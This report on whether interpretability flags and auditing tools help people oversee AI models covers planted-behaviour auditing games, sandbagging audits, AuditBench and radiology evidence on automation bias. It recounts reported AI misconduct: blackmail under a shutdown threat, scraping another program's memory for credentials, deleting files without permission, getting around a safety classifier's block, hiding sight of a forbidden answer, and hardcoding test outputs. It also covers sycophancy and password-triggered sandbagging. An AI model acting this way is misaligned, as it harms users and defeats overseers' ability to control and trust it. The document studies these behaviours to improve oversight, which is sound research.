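To find out whether a probe is responding to something other than its target, researchers have to guess what that might be. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) considers whether deception probes instead measure entropy, which is roughly how uncertain the model is. It tests the probes after removing entropy's influence. *Caught in the Act* (2025) repeatedly removes the direction a probe has found and trains a new probe, to count how many separate directions carry information about deception. It also traces which parts of the input contributed to a probe's score.

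A model may also represent an action accurately without taking it. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was given information that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Just before the model's reply, "leverage" and "threatening" were prominent in the lens, but it did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal directions for recognising a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180 runs. An overseer who treated these words as proof of blackmail would have been wrong in every run of the unaltered model, although the words did point to a real risk.

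A suspicious state can also restrain the model. In one Claude Code session, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model tended to call the task unsafe and refuse, although Anthropic had expected it to search more. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered it and worked by ordinary means. Anthropic suspects that weak activation makes the model think of the risky action, and that strong activation also makes it see the action as wrong.

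A harmful action may follow an internal state that nobody would think to flag. Anthropic examined real sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and compared the moments before these actions with similar moments when the model stopped to think. Directions for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" also made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. This is stronger evidence than a flag alone because it compares similar situations with different outcomes, then tests whether changing the state changes the behaviour.

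Even when the model has clearly done something wrong, its activations may not show that it knew. A safety classifier once blocked the same model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model then planned a version in which the user would supply the setting at launch. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer described the plan as a legitimate way to do the job. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not as evidence that the model thought this was wrong.

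Timing can help settle such questions. In the episode mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview came across a forbidden answer through a database search that was too broad, then hid that it had seen it. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed as the model disguised what it knew. In this case, its written reasoning showed the same intention.

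The absence of a flag is harder to interpret. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. It supplied a correct one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. The model had used the concept without making it available to report. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

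SAE features have gaps too. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, the verbalizer referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. But the instructions had mentioned how the model would earn its reward, so the verbalizer may have been repeating information from the prompt. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent awareness influenced the deletion.

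## Whether flagging tools help auditors find planted behaviours

A tool can flag the right item and still not help the person using it. To find out whether it helps, researchers compare auditors who have the tool with auditors who don't. They use models with planted behaviours, which are faults that researchers deliberately train into a model to test whether auditors find them. The tool's benefit is

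uplift = share of audits that succeed with the tool − share that succeed without it

Most of these tests are versions of the auditing game that Olah's team played with image classifiers. A red team plants a behaviour in a language model and often trains the model to hide it. A blue team then has a limited time to find the behaviour without knowing what it is.

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what behaviour was planted. A fair comparison of a dozen tools would therefore require many auditors, and games with human auditors have involved only a few small teams.

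### A hidden objective and four teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game in which auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. A red team had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, then trained it not to reveal this objective. Kocher and colleagues note that there were 52 biases to uncover. The resulting habits included putting chocolate in recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, auditors had to identify the objective behind all the habits, not just notice one of them.

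Three of the four blue teams succeeded. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), reports that the teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. It adds that success relied heavily on having samples of that data, and that the team without them failed. Kocher and colleagues estimate that the effort took tens of researcher-hours.

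One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team could have been unlucky. But Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* supports the same conclusion. It explains that interpretability tools enabled an auditor to win this game by helping to trace the model's odd behaviour to its training data. The tools directed attention usefully, but to data that outside auditors rarely get to see.

Anthropic later used the same model to test its natural language autoencoder, the system that contains its activation verbalizer. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the auditor's win rate was 12 to 15%, four to five times the baselines. That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

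### The sandbagging audit

Every auditor in the 2025 game examined a model with a planted behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including models that were not sandbagging. Their blue team of three or four people received five models and had to judge which were sandbagging on tests of ability. The red team had trained two of the five to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It had also given some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors.

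In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The last two columns show how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
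| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the team was right only about Oak. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". If it had called all five models sound, it would have been right about three. Even its success with Oak was partly luck, because it was more suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, where Oak was not sandbagging, than on the hacking challenges. (The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on each sandbagger to win.)

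Transcripts and prompting misled the team most. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts treated a score of 49.9% as suspicious, because a model hiding its ability might aim for a result neither too good nor too bad.

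The probes did better. Across many tests, their scores were more consistently high for Cedar than for any other model. But they also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and the team couldn't establish what the probes had learned to detect, so it gave them little weight and cleared Cedar. In terms of the earlier formula, the probes had flagged the fault, but the auditors had not recognised it.

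The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that methods that look inside a model were significantly more promising than those that rely on its outputs. However, the rules favoured this result, because the red team could train its models to defeat methods based on outputs but not those based on activations.

In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question, expecting a sandbagger's score to jump. Cedar's score jumped, and the team changed its mind about that model. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges, where the researchers later found that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 percentage points. Baobab's score on a science test also rose by ten points, so the team continued to suspect it. The team's final score was two out of five.

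The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game. In 40 person-hours, it caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations. But the red team had made little effort to mislead anyone. An auditor's success rate therefore reflects how the red team made the models as much as it reflects the auditor's tools.

### AuditBench: thousands of audits by an AI

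*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an investigator agent, an AI system that uses a set of tools to audit another model. Researchers can run the agent on the same model repeatedly because the agent has no memory of earlier attempts.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular situations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also taught the model not to confess in two ways. One gave it evasive answers to imitate, and the tougher one also penalised confessions. Using every combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession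 produced 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration and more than 11,000 overall.

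| What the agent had | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and an unassisted version of any of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply. In the assisted versions, a second AI writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent receives all the results.

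One planted model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When user sampling made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. On one version of the model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with user sampling, but rarely with chat alone.

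Five of the tools used the model's internals. Two steered the model, one towards honesty and one towards confession. The other three were an SAE, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of internal tools on success |
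|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating evasive answers | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitating evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also penalised for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Also penalised for confessing | −3.8 points |

The gain in the first row is modest and comes from the models that were easiest to audit, on which assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time. On the hardest models, shown in the last row, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

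These results seem to contradict the sandbagging audit, where looking inside the model was more promising than prompting. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Flattering users or favouring Russia is visible in a model's text once an auditor finds the right prompt, whereas Cedar's wrong answers looked just like those of an honest, weaker model.

AuditBench also limited how the agent could use the three tools that read activations. The tools gave the agent a report on 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance, so if the agent became suspicious about a subject, it could not run them on text about that subject.

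AuditBench's scoring ignores false alarms. An agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the agent could never accuse a sound one. In the sandbagging audit, three of the blue team's four mistakes in phase one were false accusations. A tool that made an auditor suspicious of everything would do badly in that audit but might not lower the auditor's score on AuditBench.

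### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools' output directly, using a classifier that was given the planted behaviour to determine whether the output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on this check failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

**The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent had prefilling, it often made the model begin with words the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions of these tools largely solved this by generating varied prompts themselves, which is why they did much better than the unassisted ones.

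**Noisy tool output draws the agent away from better leads.** Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The summaries of earlier tests caused a similar problem. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. The summaries redirected the agents' attention, which on average did slightly more harm than good.

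**The agent has the evidence but doesn't form the right hypothesis.** One model with a planted behaviour cheated on programming problems it couldn't solve. For example, if a problem's two tests checked that the program returned 17 for one input and 42 for another, the model would write a program that just returned those numbers for those inputs, and present it as a complete solution.

The SAE flagged a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and failed to find the behaviour. A good investigator might have wondered how a model could misuse a problem's expected outputs, given the model an impossible problem with visible tests, and read the program it wrote.

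The same tool helped in another case, where the planted behaviour was to criticise AI regulation whenever the model discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With the SAE, it succeeded in eight, after flagged features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led it to ask for the model's views on AI policy. The labels on these features nearly specified what to ask, whereas the programming label gave only the general subject. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with assisted prefilling.

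The argument for directing attention assumes that checking a suspected fault takes less work than finding it. That was true of both behaviours once the agent had a specific suspicion. But if a flag gives only a subject, the auditor still has to work out what to suspect, which may be most of the work.

The gap might be smaller for a better auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using tools. However, the sandbagging audit also had a gap, even though its auditors were specialists with weeks of working time between them.

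### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural faults

Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces in a model's activations, and AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes. An auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but unrelated to the prompt. For instance, if researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may be active even when nobody has mentioned it.

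In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI pick out unexpected replies and edit the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program that called randomNum(10, 2). Gemma said the call returned values from 2 to 9, but the highest possible value was 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

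Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions. The same was true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the researchers tried to improve how the tools were used.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that natural behaviours tend to have causes already in the prompt, so no out-of-place concept reveals them. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection only 0.6% of the time.

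This is a serious warning about extrapolating from planted behaviours, but the test didn't measure flagging. Claude Opus was given the odd behaviour and had to explain why it happened. An overseer who didn't know that Gemma misread such programs would still benefit from a tool that pointed to the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictor from steering or editing prompts, because either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

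Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because a red team works to conceal them. The training that plants them can also damage the model and make some tools less effective. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compares two models trained to hold false beliefs about baking cakes. Both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced relevant words more often on the less damaged model.

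Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across 19 models with harmless planted quirks. The correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and the logit lens's success was 0.76. They also retrained 80 models from another collection with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose general abilities recovered most. These are correlations for one simple tool, but they suggest that a tool can fail an auditing test because of how researchers made the model.

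AuditBench also contained an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI scan 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviour that they had not planted, and it found that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their answers. The cause was a mistake in the data used to penalise confessions. The researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The flagging tool found this real fault without being given a description of it, but the fault appeared in 20% of the transcripts, so somebody reading them at random would probably have come across it within the first few.

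### Tools and auditors that AuditBench leaves out

None of the 13 configurations gives the investigator model diffing or an anomaly detector. Sheshadri and colleagues did use diffing themselves to check three of their retrained models for side effects, and found some, including invented facts and occasional inappropriate content. The evidence that diffing helps auditors comes from narrower tests. In one, Kocher and colleagues' agent identified a model's training subject better with Diff Mining's tokens than without them.

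Adding diffing to AuditBench would require choosing a reference model. If the agent could compare each model with the original Llama, almost every difference would come from the training that planted and concealed the behaviour. A more realistic test would plant the behaviour during a large, ordinary round of fine-tuning and give the agent the model from before that round. It would also include some rounds with no planted behaviour, to measure how often the diff leads the agent to report one that isn't there.

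AuditBench's results may not carry over to people either. A person with only one tool is unlikely to ignore it in two-thirds of audits, and an experienced programmer might have guessed what the feature for programming problems meant. But a person can't read the results of 100 prompts as quickly as Claude Haiku can, so the assisted prompting tools that helped it most might help a person less.

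## How people respond to flags

A flag affects how a person looks at both the flagged item and the items the tool didn't flag. In the earlier worked example, improving people's recognition of flagged faults helped far more than improving the detector, and recognition depends on how people behave after hours of reading. Most of the good measurements of how people respond to flags come from medicine, where radiologists have worked with automatic flags since 1998.

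### Four ways attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output when it is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI literacy may not prevent automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had this training.

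Complacency means looking less carefully where a tool has flagged nothing. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, describe an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if detection software had not marked them. In their own data, 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it missed 16.7% of cancers with it and 10.4% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result, which comes from one subgroup of an observational study.

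Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly to all alarms, or not at all, when most of them are false. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms there had been in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

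People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect is very robust and that trained radiologists and airport security officers also show it. One reason is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for rare or common targets.

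A good filter counteracts the prevalence effect because it makes faults less rare in what people read. In the worked example, the second filter shortened the list and raised the share of items that were faults from 0.3% to 11.5%. If reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, they would miss about 16% of the faults on the shorter list and 30% or more of those on the longer one, even with the same time per item.

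### Two ways of flagging breast cancer

Clinics have tried two different ways of directing radiologists' attention, and researchers have counted the cancers diagnosed afterwards. In the older system, computer-aided detection, software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and the radiologist decides whether each one needs further tests. In laboratory studies, the software marked a high share of the cancers on selected mammograms. Radiologists used it on less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for computer-aided detection in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

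In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI decided how many radiologists would read each woman's scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers the trial found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many it missed.

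Each arrow in this table goes from the figure for screening without the software to the figure for screening with it. The middle column gives Lehman and colleagues' results.

| | Marks on suspicious spots, US, 1998–2002 | Marks on suspicious spots, US, 2003–2009 | AI chooses the number of readers, Sweden, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116,086 mammograms at seven clinics, before and after they adopted the software | 323,973 women | 105,915 women, assigned at random |
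| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.15 → 4.20 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| False alarms | 9.8% → 12.8% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 1.4% → 1.5% |
| Share of cancers missed until later | 19.6% → 16.0% | 12.7% → 14.7% | 26.2% → 19.5% |
| Radiologists' workload | Same scans, plus marks to check | Same scans, plus marks to check | 109,692 → 61,248 readings |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the American studies counted missed cancers for one year and the Swedish trial for about two. American radiologists also call back far more healthy women for tests than Swedish ones do.

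The marking software did little good. At the seven clinics, the biopsy rate rose by about 20% while the number of cancers found barely changed, and the apparent fall in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure, even after leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software. They also calculate that if the software helped find one additional cancer per 1,000 women, which is the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to act on one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones to find it. A radiologist used to dismissing that many marks may well dismiss the correct one too.

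In MASAI, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the riskier scans, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to reveal them only at the end of the reading.

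Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers than those in the comparison group, with only seven more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Between screenings, about 82 cancers were found in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that using AI did not leave more cancers to be found in the following two years. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate of these cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI.

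The older software gave radiologists more to look at on every scan. MASAI's AI mainly removed work, keeping the second reading for the scans most likely to show cancer. Radiologists also knew a scan's score while reading it. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", since it was meant to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. This amounts to using the prevalence effect deliberately. Hiding the marks until radiologists had searched the whole image should also have reduced complacency.

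MASAI tested all of these choices together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The software was also much better than it had been in 2009. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which a modern AI supported a single radiologist but did not decide who read which mammograms. The cancer detection rate rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, with no significant change in how many women the radiologists called back. Better software therefore probably explains part of MASAI's success.

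Older software could also be useful if clinics used it to replace the second of two radiologists reading each mammogram. An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one radiologist using the software's marks with two radiologists working without them. Of 227 cancers, the single reader with software found 198 and the pair found 199. The single reader called back slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%, but needed half as many readings.

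MASAI's results also resemble those from routine screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that among 463,094 women in Germany, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women either way. Sánchez points out, however, that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Similarly, an overseer who judges a tool by how many faults it finds may be counting some that don't matter.

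### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Radiologists know what disease they are looking for. MASAI's researchers could confirm each suspected cancer with a biopsy and find most of the missed ones in a cancer registry within about two years. No such registry exists for faults in AI models. If nobody notices that a coding assistant favours one cloud provider, no count of missed faults will include that bias, and the tool that failed to flag it will look better than it is.

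The radiologists in MASAI also had experience and feedback that people reviewing AI models may lack. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and most had over five years of experience. They could learn from what happened to the women they called back. Someone reviewing features from a new model may never have seen a confirmed example of the fault they are checking for, and may never find out whether they judged it correctly.

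AI assistance also seems to help people more when they look for something visible than when they reason about an unfamiliar case. Sánchez contrasts the gains in screening with a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Deciding whether a transcript shows deception, or what a feature for programming problems might mean, is more like diagnosing a written case than spotting a tumour.

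The four effects probably carry over to AI oversight, because they describe how people divide their attention and some of them appear in tasks as different as reading mammograms and searching luggage. The size of MASAI's benefit probably doesn't carry over.

### Experiments with people overseeing AI

Early experiments tested whether an AI assistant could help people judge things beyond their own ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching experiment, which used questions that were too hard for the participants and the AI but not for specialists. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability falls between the participants' and the specialists'. Specialists know the right answers, so researchers can check the participants' answers.

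The participants took two tests, one of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and one of questions about long passages they didn't have time to read properly. They could discuss each question with the unreliable chatbot, and they outscored it, so they must have rejected at least some of its wrong answers. The experiment used the simplest possible form of help, and its chatbot is now long out of date. Participants also had a specific question to answer, whereas an overseer often doesn't know what to ask.

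OpenAI's CriticGPT, published in 2024, came closer to flagging because it pointed out possible bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. On naturally occurring bugs, human judges preferred its criticisms to those written by people in 63% of comparisons. Judges also preferred reviews by people using CriticGPT to reviews by people working alone more than 60% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary problems than it did alone, so the human reviewers were useful partly because they rejected some of its flags. These results, too, are now mainly of historical interest, since both the code and the critics have changed a great deal.

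In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how an AI assistant should present its findings to people checking whether AI-written statements were true. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and the relevant evidence, they were better at deciding when to trust it. This is a strong reason to show reviewers the passages that activated a feature before showing them the feature's label.

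People also supervise AI agents in their everyday work. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of checking every action, they seem to intervene when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of their time, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions they miss.

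### The warning about GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how a company can disregard a human warning when its metrics look good. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

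Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk with the new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". The testers' vague sense that something was off came from these sessions, but no tester named sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance. Neither the discussions nor the research had produced a test that the model had to take before launch.

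The prepared tests and the user trial had both looked good, but OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had used in training. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting this fault.

The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track progress. The testers' unease therefore did not formally count in OpenAI's decision to launch. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then took about a day to restore the old version of the model.

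Anthropic suggests that a diffing tool might have caught the sycophancy in time. The tool would probably have flagged something, because OpenAI had both versions of the model and sycophancy is common enough in ordinary conversation that a suitable set of prompts would have brought it out. A single SAE or a comparison of the two models' replies might have worked better than Anthropic's crosscoder.

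Recognising the fault would have been harder. If the diff had listed a feature for warm, agreeable replies among hundreds of other changes, a reviewer could have taken it as a sign of success, because OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were meant to improve its personality and helpfulness.

Even if a reviewer had recognised the problem, OpenAI would still have had to act on it. A diff would have given the testers a more specific complaint, and they could have measured how often the new version endorsed a user's bad idea when the old one did not. That evidence would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling. But the favourable user ratings and the rules about what could block a launch would have been the same. The diff might have changed the decision, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it would have. A simple test for sycophancy would also have had a good chance of changing it, with much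 less work, because OpenAI already knew about the risk.

### Giving reviewers a fair chance

Reviewers need to be able to disagree with the tool. In MASAI, the AI labelled about 1% of scans as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call the women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%. If they had called back all of them, the total number of women called back would have risen by about 400, or more than a third. An AI developer could ask reviewers to write down their own judgement before they see the tool's score or explanation. It should also avoid making disagreement more work than agreement, as it would if it required a written justification only when a reviewer dismisses a flag.

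Somebody also has to review items that the tool did not flag. In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, however low its score. Overseers of AI models can't read everything, but they can mix some randomly chosen unflagged items into each reviewer's queue without saying which they are. This makes it harder for reviewers to rely on the tool, though it takes more time and attention. Adding 50 unflagged features to the 148 in the worked example would lower the share of faults in the queue from 11.5% to about 8.6%. It would also give reviewers practice in judging for themselves. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI arrived. This was a simple comparison of two periods, so something else may have caused the decline.

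Inserting known faults can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Many countries require airports to do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns immediately that the threat was a test, and the airport can retrain screeners who do poorly. An overseer could similarly add 20 planted faults to a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That range is wide, so a useful measurement takes several rounds or several reviewers.

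Known targets may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the real targets and raised hardly any false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making Ts seem more common, which drew people's eyes towards similar shapes, and that the feedback itself did not help.

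Inserting known targets mostly helped people find similar targets. In an experiment with two kinds of target, people improved most on the kind that the researchers inserted more often. A reviewer who regularly sees planted examples of flattery might get better at spotting flattery but not sabotage. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieved. Inserted faults are therefore better for measuring attention than for improving it, and overseers should vary them widely.

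Someone also needs the authority to act on what reviewers find, including by delaying a launch. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and the user trials look good. Under that policy, the testers' unease could have stopped the update without any new tool. But the policy depends on whoever applies it, just as the response to the alert before the Hugging Face breach depended on the on-call staff. Deciding in advance which findings will stop a test or a launch would leave less to the judgement of people under pressure to keep going.

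## Whether flags stay informative when training responds to them

A developer that acts on a flag usually changes how it trains the model. The tool may then raise fewer flags on the next version, either because the model has fewer faults or because the tool no longer detects them. An overseer who sees only the shorter list can't tell which. How likely the second explanation is depends on what the developer did with the flags.

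### Four uses of a flag

*System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers sampled tens of thousands of transcripts from the model's training and used other Claude models to summarise them. In one transcript, Sonnet 5's reasoning identified a huge number as the rigorous answer to a problem, but also included a guess that whoever set the problem probably wanted a small one. The reasoning called 300 the "SAFEST bet", and the model gave that answer. A tool could flag every transcript in which the model's reasoning includes a guess about what the grader wants.

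The developer could use the flags only for auditing and not change the training in response. Training then doesn't penalize the model for revealing its guesses, so the flags stay as informative as they were.

It could also use the flags to find and repair faulty training material. If the answer key for this problem does list 300, it rewards a wrong answer. Correcting the key would reward the rigorous answer instead, even in attempts that the tool missed, because the same key grades them all. Deleting the flagged transcripts from a fine-tuning set would be a worse repair, because the model would still learn from wrong answers whose reasoning didn't look suspicious.

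Or the developer could train several versions and release the one with the fewest flags. This would favor versions that guess less, but also versions that guess just as often and rarely mention it.

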